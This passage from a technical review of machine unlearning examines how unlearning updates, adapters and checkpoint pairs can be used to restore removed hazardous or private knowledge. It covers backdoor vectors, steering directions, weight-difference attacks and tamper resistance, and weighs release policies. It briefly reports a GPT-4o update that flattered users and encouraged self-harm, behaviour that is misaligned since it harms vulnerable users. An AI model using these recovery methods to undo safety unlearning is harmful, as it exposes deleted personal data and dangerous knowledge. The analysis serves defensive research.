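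Updates for single languages gave mixed results. Adding the update from a Turkish fine-tune of the older instruction-tuned model to the newer one raised the newer model's score on a Turkish knowledge test from 27.7% to 43.2%. A Malagasy update raised the Malagasy score from 27.6% to 32.3%, but a Sinhala update lowered the Sinhala score slightly, from 33.0% to 32.3%. The newer model was already better at Sinhala than the fine-tuned older one.

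To find out when such transfers fail, Lin and colleagues took five checkpoints from the training of one model, OLMo 2 7B. Three came from general training on web text and two from a second stage with better, more specialised data. They fine-tuned each checkpoint on the same maths problems and added the resulting updates to the other checkpoints. The table gives accuracy on school maths for four of the five.

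| Target checkpoint | No update | Update from early web stage | Update from end of web stage | Update from middle of second stage | Its own fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early web stage | 13.2% | – | 14.3% | 11.8% | 45.1% |
| End of web stage | 24.4% | 32.0% | – | 22.6% | 60.4% |
| Middle of second stage | 64.5% | 27.5% | 68.6% | – | 75.7% |
| End of second stage | 65.5% | 19.6% | 70.3% | 77.1% | 75.5% |

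The update from the middle of the second stage worked slightly better on the final checkpoint than the final checkpoint's own fine-tuning did. The final checkpoint's update brought the middle checkpoint to 72.9%, slightly below the 75.7% from its own fine-tuning. However, the update from the early web stage cut the final checkpoint's accuracy by more than two-thirds. All these checkpoints come from one training run, so a different ordering of neurons can't explain the drop. The suggested explanation is that updates transfer best between linearly connected models. Siddiqui and colleagues also linked linear connectivity to how easily fine-tuning reverses unlearning.

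The stronger checkpoints also benefited more from their neighbours' updates. The end-of-web checkpoint gained at most 8 points from the updates in the table, although its own fine-tuning added 36. An unlearning update from an old, weak model might therefore work better on a strong related model than the strong model's update would on the weak one, if the two are close enough.

An update that fails to transfer can still be a useful starting point for more training. After fine-tuning on the maths problems, the final checkpoint reached 78.6% with the damaging early update, about three points higher than without it. Recovering removed knowledge this way would require some of the forget set or similar material. Someone with that material could fine-tune the unlearned model without the borrowed update, which might only make the training a little more effective.

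### Aligning separately trained models

When two models have the same architecture but started from different random weights, one can try to match the order of their neurons before moving the update. This is called re-basin because it aims to bring both models into the same low-loss region, or basin. Rinaldi and colleagues' method needs only the two models' weights and no data. In ordinary layers, it pairs the neurons whose weights are most alike. Attention layers group their neurons into heads, and mixing neurons from different heads would change the model's outputs, so the method first pairs whole heads and then pairs the neurons within each pair of heads. It then reorders the weight difference in the same way and adds it to the target model.

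Heads are compared by the singular values (σ) of their weight matrices. Reordering the neurons inside a head doesn't change these values, so two heads can be matched before the correct order of their neurons is known.

The experiments used two CLIP models, which relate images to text, each trained on a different dataset. The table shows the change in the target model's accuracy, in percentage points, after adding a vector from the other model.

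| Task | Target's accuracy | Vector added as it was | Vector added after alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite pictures | 49.0% | −7.6 | +5.0 |
| Textures | 47.5% | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| Traffic signs | 43.4% | −5.4 | +1.1 |
| House numbers | 46.0% | −22.0 | +3.6 |

With alignment, the transferred update improved accuracy slightly instead of reducing it. The fine-tuned source models were more than 95% accurate except on textures, so the transfer achieved at most about a tenth of the possible improvement. Using ten labelled pictures per class to choose a separate strength for each layer raised the gain on house numbers to 10.5 points. Text classification showed similar changes, with gains of 2.5 to 6.5 points after alignment.

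Someone could try the same method with an unlearning update. Unlearning usually changes the weights so little that the target model should be almost as easy to align as it was before unlearning. But if the transferred update had only a tenth of its effect, most of the unlearning would remain, and tuning the update's strength by layer would again require examples of the removed material. Reordering neurons also can't help where the target has no neuron with the same function, or where the two architectures differ in size.

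### A removal vector that worked on other models

In *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025) transferred an unlearning update from one model to another, but to remove a backdoor rather than to restore removed knowledge. They planted backdoors in image classifiers built on CLIP by adding a trigger, such as a small patch, to 3% of the training pictures and giving those pictures a false label. The classifier then assigned the false label to pictures containing the trigger.

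Abdelraheem and colleagues used task-vector subtraction to remove the backdoor, with 2,000 pictures that had the trigger as the forget set. On ImageNet with the patch trigger, this lowered the attack's success rate from 93.6% to 2.0% and accuracy on normal pictures from 67.2% to 63.9%. They then subtracted the ImageNet classifier's vector from two classifiers trained on other datasets with the same trigger. They report that it remained effective on both, even though the trigger led to a different false label in one of them.

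Both classifiers were fine-tuned from the same base, and transfer is most likely to work between such models. To restore the backdoor, someone would add the vector to another fine-tune of that base that had already unlearned it. This seems likely to work, since the vector comes from fine-tuning on pictures with the trigger. But a backdoor is one simple rule, and the experimenters planted it in the same form in every model. Two companies' models may store the same customer's address in quite different ways, and the companies may hold different facts about her.

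### A direction borrowed from another unlearning run

*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* restored forgotten answers using an unlearning run on different facts. It used TOFU's questions about invented authors, translated from English into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish, with Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B. The researchers fine-tuned a model on all 200 authors in one language, then made it unlearn two of them. Their main unlearning method trains the model to prefer "I don't know" to the true answer. A separate language model judged whether each answer agreed with the truth.

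Unlearning in one language often affected others. A Qwen model trained on the authors in Turkish answered 99% of the forget-set questions correctly in Turkish but only 11% in English. Yet unlearning the two authors in English lowered its Turkish score by 55 points. A model trained in English did poorly on German questions, but telling it to reply in English raised its score on them by 61 points. So the model could often retrieve a fact when asked in another language, even when it couldn't give the answer in that language.

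Unlearning mainly changed the activations in the later layers, where the model turns retrieved information into words. In the early and middle layers, the activations for questions in different languages were about as similar as before unlearning. This suggested that the knowledge remained and that unlearning mostly suppressed the answers.

To test this, the researchers went back to the fine-tuned model and ran a second, auxiliary unlearning on authors from the retain set. They gave English questions about these other authors to the fine-tuned model and to the auxiliary unlearned model, and averaged the difference in activations at each layer. This gave one direction g per layer. While the first unlearned model answered questions about its own forgotten authors, they replaced its activation h at three consecutive layers with

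h − s‖h‖g,

where ‖h‖ is the length of the activation and s sets the strength.

This recovered about 50% of the lost knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma. Directions computed from English questions also recovered some of the forgotten answers in the other languages, particularly Chinese, and directions from Chinese questions gave similar results. Random directions of the same length helped much less. The pattern also held for gradient ascent and NPO, which don't train the model to refuse.

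The borrowed direction came from other authors, so it can't have contained the forgotten answers. Those answers must still have been in the target model, and subtracting the direction removed something that both unlearning runs had added, presumably a general push away from answering. This part of an update seems the most likely to transfer between models, but it also reveals the least about the forget set. A model that never went through unlearning would have no such push to remove, so subtracting the direction should do little to strengthen its knowledge.

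The researchers changed the model's activations while it ran, not its weights, so the result doesn't show that unlearning updates themselves transfer. Both unlearned models also came from the same fine-tuned parent model, which makes them more alike than most pairs of related models. Computing g required that parent, and anyone who has it can ask it directly about the forgotten authors. An attacker without it might instead run the auxiliary unlearning on the unlearned model and compare the activations before and after, but the researchers didn't test this.

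The recovery figures are also a worst case, because the researchers used the forget set itself to choose the strength (0.5 for English and Chinese, 0.8 for the other languages) and the number of layers. An attacker who didn't know the answers would probably recover less. The forget set also covered only simple facts about two authors, which the model had learned in fine-tuning. Knowledge from pre-training may behave differently.

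### Several updates on one base

Updates can also interfere with each other on a single model. In *CATA*, Lin, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a developer receives removal requests one after another. For each request to remove a class of pictures, they compute a task-vector subtraction update from the original CLIP model and keep only its largest entries. The simplest way to combine these updates is to add a multiple of their average to the original model.

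With five ImageNet classes, this let later updates partly undo earlier ones, although nobody was trying to restore the removed knowledge. Accuracy on the first class fell from 64% in the original model to 0% after its removal. It was still 0% after the third request, but rose to 4% after the fourth and 16% after the fifth. Accuracy on the fourth class also rose, from 2% to 8%, and accuracy on the fifth was still 34% after its own removal.

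Lin and colleagues attribute this to updates that push the same weight in opposite directions. Their method, CATA, adds up the updates for each weight and averages only those with the same sign as the total. Suppose three updates would change a weight by −0.04, +0.01 and −0.02. The total is negative, so CATA drops the +0.01 and averages the other two, which gives −0.03. A plain average gives about −0.017. With CATA, accuracy stayed at 0% on the first four classes and fell to 2% on the fifth. Accuracy on the remaining classes was 54.3%, compared with 57.7% for plain averaging and 59.4% for the original model.

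Conflicting signs may be only part of the explanation. Averaging five updates also reduces each to a fifth of its strength, and dropping some entries makes the average larger. In a separate test of CATA, a larger overall scale reduced the return of removed classes. Comparing the two ways of averaging at the same total length would show how much the signs matter.

Accuracy on a removed class can also rise without the knowledge returning. With a competing method, accuracy on the first class rose from 0% to 74%, but accuracy on the remaining classes was 0.01%. That model was probably labeling most pictures as the first class.

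This interference also affects anyone trying to reverse a single unlearning request. If a model contains the plain average of five updates, subtracting a fifth of one update cancels it exactly, but subtracting all of it takes the weights past the original in that direction. After CATA's filtering, no single fraction works, because the change to each weight averages a different selection of updates. Someone with only one of the five updates could then undo that request only approximately, and might weaken or strengthen the effects of the other four.

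## Should unlearning updates and adapters be published?

The risk of publishing an unlearning update depends mainly on whether the original model is already public and whether the removed material could hurt someone. If anyone can download the original and the forget set is about baseball, the update can do little harm. If the original was private, or the forget set is a patient's record, publishing the update could undo the deletion. The risk also depends on whether the developer releases the update as a finished model, an adapter, a file of weight differences or a pair of checkpoints.

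### What each form of release gives away

| Form of release | What a recipient can compute | Does withdrawing the original help once copies exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearned weights alone | Neither the original nor the exact update | It stops new downloads; if the original was never public, there is nothing to withdraw |
| Base model plus unlearning adapter | Original, unlearned model and update | It stops new downloads, as long as no merged model stays online with the adapter |
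| Weight difference alone | Which weights changed, and either model from the other | Only if the unlearned model is also unavailable |
| Paired checkpoints | The exact update, and both models' predictions for any text | It stops new downloads |
| Successive versions | An update for every pair of versions the recipient saved | Only against people who hadn't saved the old versions |

Releasing only the unlearned weights reveals the least, but it isn't completely safe. For example, 4-bit compression can bring back removed knowledge, a finding that the forum post *reversing unlearning with compression techniques* replicates on TOFU with a newer Llama model.

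Publishing a weight difference lets anyone who has the unlearned model recover the original by subtraction, even if the developer has taken the original offline. Although the difference can't be run as a model by itself, it can still reveal forgotten words if it covers all the weights, because it then includes the changes to the token embeddings that *TRACE* uses to find those words. Adapters often leave the embeddings unchanged, so they may not reveal the words this way.

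The attack in *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* needs only a model released before removal requests and an updated one released after them, which is hard for a provider to avoid. A company that gets twelve requests in a year and releases a new model after each one publishes twelve updates, each computed from one person's data. Releasing a new model every three months would produce four updates that each mix about three people's data, making individual records harder to recover. But some people's data would then stay in the public model for up to three months longer.

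Withdrawing a model does not remove existing copies. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. When an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 made it flatter users and encourage self-harm, OpenAI switched back to the previous version. It couldn't have done that with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights are public and had over 3 million downloads a month.

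### Releases whose original is public

The Center for AI Safety released *Zephyr RMU*, a version of Zephyr-7B from which RMU had removed knowledge of biosecurity and cybersecurity. The release contains full weights, not an adapter, and its page links to the original public model and to the texts that the Center used for unlearning. Unlearning reduced the model's general ability only slightly, as its score on MT-Bench, a conversation test marked out of 10, fell from 7.33 to 7.10.

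Microsoft's *Llama2-7b-WhoIsHarryPotter* (2023) is also a full set of weights. Microsoft made it by training the chat version of Llama 2 for 120 steps, which took half an hour on four GPUs. It describes the model as a proof of concept for others to test and improve. Meta also offers the original weights for download, but users must first accept its licence, according to AMD's *Llama 2 (7B)* page.

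Neither release adds restoration risk, because anyone who wants the removed knowledge can download the original model. The releases could still help someone strengthen that knowledge beyond its level in the original, but this seems unlikely for both methods. Reversing an RMU update past the original weights should mostly add the reverse of RMU's meaningless signal to the activations. Microsoft trained its model to give replacement answers, such as "Sarah and Emily" for Harry's best friends, so reversing that update should mainly make the replacements less likely, and the original model rarely gives them anyway. No published experiment appears to have tested either prediction.

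Hugging Face user shirasko has published a small adapter, *gemma-2-2b-it-crisp-baseball*, that makes Google's Gemma 2 2B forget baseball. Accuracy fell from 84% to 40% on the baseball questions used to choose the settings, but only from 64% to 50% on held-out questions. The page also reports 62% in a relearning test, so a little training may reverse most of the held-out loss. The code on the page loads the public Gemma model before applying the adapter, so every user already has the original.

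Such releases are becoming common in research. The collection that includes shirasko's *qwen3.5-2b-rmu-baseball* has 80 items, and OpenUnlearning, a toolkit for comparing unlearning methods, has a public repository of trained and unlearned models. Readers can still identify which models form a pair when the publisher leaves out documentation. OPTML Group's *Reva*, another unlearned version of Zephyr, has an empty description, but the page's automatic labels name both the original and the forget set. Other people also copy the models. TensorBlock's *Zephyr_RMU-GGUF* is a set of compressed versions of the Center's model, and these copies would stay online if the Center deleted its own.

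All these models had public originals, and the developers chose what to remove as a demonstration. These examples don't show that a company could safely publish an update that removes a customer's records from a private fine-tune.

### Replication and proof of deletion

Much of what researchers know about the weaknesses of unlearning comes from published models. Because both Zephyr models were available, Zhong and Raghunathan could test whether RMU had removed knowledge or only hidden it. If developers released only benchmark scores, other researchers would have to repeat the unlearning and couldn't be sure they had made the same model.

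The second reason to publish is that a person who asks for deletion may want evidence that it happened. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, propose a score for this. For each token of an answer, the provider calculates

log p₀ − log pᵤ,

where p₀ is the token's probability under the original model and pᵤ its probability under the unlearned one, and then averages over the answer. If unlearning lowers a forgotten answer's token probabilities from 0.5 to 0.05, the score is 2.3. For a retained answer whose probabilities slip from 0.5 to 0.45, it is about 0.1. Deletion is auditable in this sense if forgotten answers reliably score higher than retained ones. On TOFU's largest forget set, Tiwary and colleagues judged eight of eleven unlearning methods auditable. Plain gradient ascent was among the three that failed, presumably because it also damages the retained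 answers.

The provider can't calculate this score without the original model, so if it deletes the original to honour a request, it can no longer prove that it did so. If it publishes both models instead, anyone with a copy of their own record can check whether it was unlearned without trusting the provider. But publishing both would also help attackers, because the attack in *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* extracts records by amplifying the same difference in log-probabilities.

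A high score also doesn't prove that the information is gone. For methods that fail the audit, Tiwary and colleagues offer an extra training stage called GapWiden. It trains the unlearned model until forgotten answers score at least 6, which means their tokens are typically about 400 times less likely than before. After that, a good audit result mainly shows that the provider trained the model to pass the audit. The target may also be too high. In Luong and Chen's TOFU experiment, a model that had never seen the authors differed from the original by only 2.45 on the same scale, though the models were different. GapWiden also made it easier for outsiders to recognise forgotten data.

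Tests that only ask the model questions are weak evidence too. Lizzo and Heck found that a model made to unlearn authors in Hindi passed the forgetting test in Hindi, but not consistently in other languages. An auditor with the weights can look for changes that such questions miss. This is a reason to give auditors access to the weights, which can be done without publishing them. Barez and colleagues list audits with different levels of model access as a component of effective unlearning.

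### Training a model to describe its own weight changes

Auditors may eventually be able to learn what changed in a model by asking it. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2026) introduce a method for training an adapter to make this possible, called Diff Interpretation Tuning, in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*. They first fine-tune thousands of copies of one model, each on a known subject. Then they train a single adapter that, when added to any of these copies, makes the copy answer "What topic were you trained on?" correctly. Finally, they add the adapter to copies that were not used to train it.

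In one test, each copy had a hidden topic, such as basketball, that it mentioned only if the prompt began with a secret code. Goel and colleagues trained the adapter on 4,660 copies and tested it on 100 others. A language model rated each answer's similarity to the true topic from 1 to 5.

| Method, on Qwen3-4B | Average score |
|---|---|
| Asking the fine-tuned model directly | 1.21 |
| Guessing from its answers to 20 ordinary questions | 1.38 |
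| Asking it with the trained adapter added | 4.76 |

The adapter didn't need the secret code, and it did almost as well when the trigger was an invisible character. In a second experiment, each copy had learned 100 invented news stories based on the same headline, which none of them stated. A separately trained adapter averaged a score of 4.22 at recovering the headline, compared with 1.00 for asking directly.

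The method has clear limits. The topic adapter scored only 1.25 on news headlines, and the news adapter only 1.22 on topics. The adapters that Goel and colleagues trained to report the secret codes got none of 100 right on any of the five models tested. The researchers suggest that a model can more easily trigger and describe a behaviour than work out which input would trigger it.

None of the weight changes in these tests came from unlearning. An adapter for unlearning updates would need thousands of example updates with known forget sets, and it isn't clear that it would work, because unlearning reduces what a model can output about a topic rather than adding to it. If the adapter did work, an auditor could use it to check the developer's claims about what was removed, but a stranger could also use it to find out what the developer wanted to hide. The stranger would probably learn the general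 subject before any exact details. The headlines were recoverable after training on 100 stories about the same event, whereas a private record may appear only once.

### Privacy and misuse risks

*TRACE* reconstructs deleted text from the model snapshots before and after unlearning, which providers often keep for audits, debugging and rolling back mistakes. It recommends controlling access to these snapshots. Comparing them can also help attackers identify which texts were removed, even without reconstructing any. *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that on the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo, attacks that compared the original and unlearned models did this better than standard attacks that queried only the original. Unlearning also made many of the retained texts easier to identify.

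Withholding the original doesn't entirely remove this risk. In a Stanford student project, Mou tested 258 models unlearned with four methods and identified forget-set examples from the traces of unlearning with 99% accuracy in the best case. This suggests that someone could use an unlearned model to find out whose data it once contained.

When a developer removes hazardous knowledge, the subject is usually public, so the greater concern is that someone could restore the knowledge, rather than find out what was removed. If a capable original model has never been released, publishing its unlearned version together with the update amounts to releasing the original. Casper and colleagues point out that users of open models can remove safeguards, spread modified copies and avoid monitoring, and that the developer can't reverse any of this.

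Researchers can replicate results without these risks by using data about invented authors or baseball, and an auditor can check a deletion privately. So there seems to be little reason to publish an update that a company computed from real people's private records.

### Filtering the training data instead

Developers can avoid creating an unlearning update by keeping unwanted material out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* with 6.9-billion-parameter models trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 papers in the WMDP biology forget set, then flagged every training document that contained at least two of them. The strictest filter removed all flagged documents, about 8% of the main training set. A milder version passed flagged documents from the final training stage to a classifier,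 which restored the harmless ones. The whole filtering process took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the models the missing subject by fine-tuning them on the WMDP biology papers. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly weakened the added safeguards but didn't raise the filtered models' biology scores. This is probably because the filtered models had no suppressed knowledge to recover and had to learn the subject from the beginning.

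O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps isn't many, and that someone able to run 100 could cheaply run thousands more. They expect good data to be harder to obtain, since the WMDP datasets and tests reportedly cost over $200,000 to make. The filtered models could also answer biology questions when the prompt included a passage with the answer. Circuit breaking, which disrupts activations on the target topic, stopped models from using the passage this way, but no defence withstood fine-tuning combined with such a passage. Casper and colleagues cite another study in which filtering was ineffective on gpt-oss, so the details of the filter may matter a great deal.

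The research group EleutherAI has published a counterpart, *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, trained in the same way on the unfiltered data. It is one of 18 models the group released, partly so that others could compare models. Most of them come with checkpoints from during training. The table shows accuracy for three of the 18 models. In the second test, the models see each answer separately instead of choosing from a list.

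| Model | WMDP biology, multiple choice | WMDP biology, answers shown separately | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strictest filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Unfiltered, with circuit breaking and adversarial training | 27.4% | 24.4% | 42.7% |

The safeguards added after training give scores at least as low as filtering does, but they were easier to remove in the fine-tuning tests.

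The unfiltered and filtered models form much the same kind of pair as an original model and an exactly retrained one. Anyone who wants the missing hazardous knowledge can download the unfiltered version. The risk seems small for these models, because they are weak and can't follow instructions. But a developer that released both versions of a highly capable model would lose the benefit of filtering. Filtering avoids leaving a revealing pair only if the developer never trains an unfiltered version or keeps it private.

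Filtering also requires the developer to know before training what to leave out. It suits whole subjects such as virology, but it can't help a customer who asks for deletion after training unless the developer retrains the model. Retraining would create a new pair of models to compare if the old version was public.

### Merging, restricted access and noise

If the original model is private, the developer's easiest precaution is to merge the unlearning adapter into the weights before release, so that the public gets only the unlearned model. This is less convenient for users, who must download a full model instead of a small file and can't easily combine the adapter with others. The developer also has to keep the adapter private for as long as the merged model is in use. Merging offers no protection if the original model is public.

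Restricted access would let selected researchers or auditors study both checkpoints, preferably on the developer's computers so that they can't copy the weights. This protects the deleted data better than publication, but fewer people can look for mistakes, and the developer chooses them. For a single deletion request, the developer could let an independent auditor calculate the score from Tiwary and colleagues and report only the result. The person who made the request would then have to trust the auditor instead of the developer.

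Adding noise to the update is less promising for language models. Noise strong enough to eliminate any gain from Wu and colleagues' attack also erased most of what the model had learned in fine-tuning. Changing the weights without changing the model's predictions doesn't protect against attacks that use its outputs.

Tiwary and colleagues suggest a different method, GapVeil, for models that users reach only through an API. The original model drafts each answer, and the system compares the draft's probabilities under the original and unlearned models. If the draft is much less likely under the unlearned model, the system rejects it and generates another without the rejected words. Averaged over the eleven methods on TOFU, scores for forgetting and for retained knowledge rose from about 0.75 to about 0.90, and forgotten data became harder to recognise. But the provider has to run two models,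 and answers about forgotten topics may take several drafts. The original model also stays in service with everything it learned, which may satisfy someone who only wants the system to stop repeating their data, but not someone who wants the data removed. The method offers no protection for open weights, because users could run the original model without the check.

### Guidance on open-weight releases

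Casper and colleagues compare their recommendations with four earlier overviews of open-weight safety, including one from the UK AI Security Institute. All four cover filtering training data and making models resistant to tampering, which includes unlearning. They also at least partly cover testing models against tampering, releasing them in stages and tracking how people use them. The comparison has no separate categories for earlier checkpoints and weight differences, but several of the recommendations affect them.

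A staged release gives the developer time to find private or dangerous material before anyone can download the weights. If the developer then unlearns that material and publishes only the corrected model, the public never gets both versions to compare. Tests for tampering could also cover attacks that use any checkpoint or adapter already online, not just the new model.

The UK institute's overview also discusses withdrawing and replacing models that turn out to be hazardous, which Casper and colleagues leave outside their paper's scope. This works well for hosted models, but when a developer replaces an open model with an unlearned version, anyone who kept the old one can get both sets of weights needed to compute the difference. Replacing the model may still be right, because most new users will get the safer version, but the developer should treat the removed material as exposed.

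Data-protection law creates another problem. A company needs the original model to prove a deletion with Tiwary and colleagues' score, but that model was trained on the data the person asked the company to delete. An update may also count as personal data if someone could reconstruct a record from it. The company could limit the problem by keeping the original model offline, giving only the auditor access, and deleting it after the audit.
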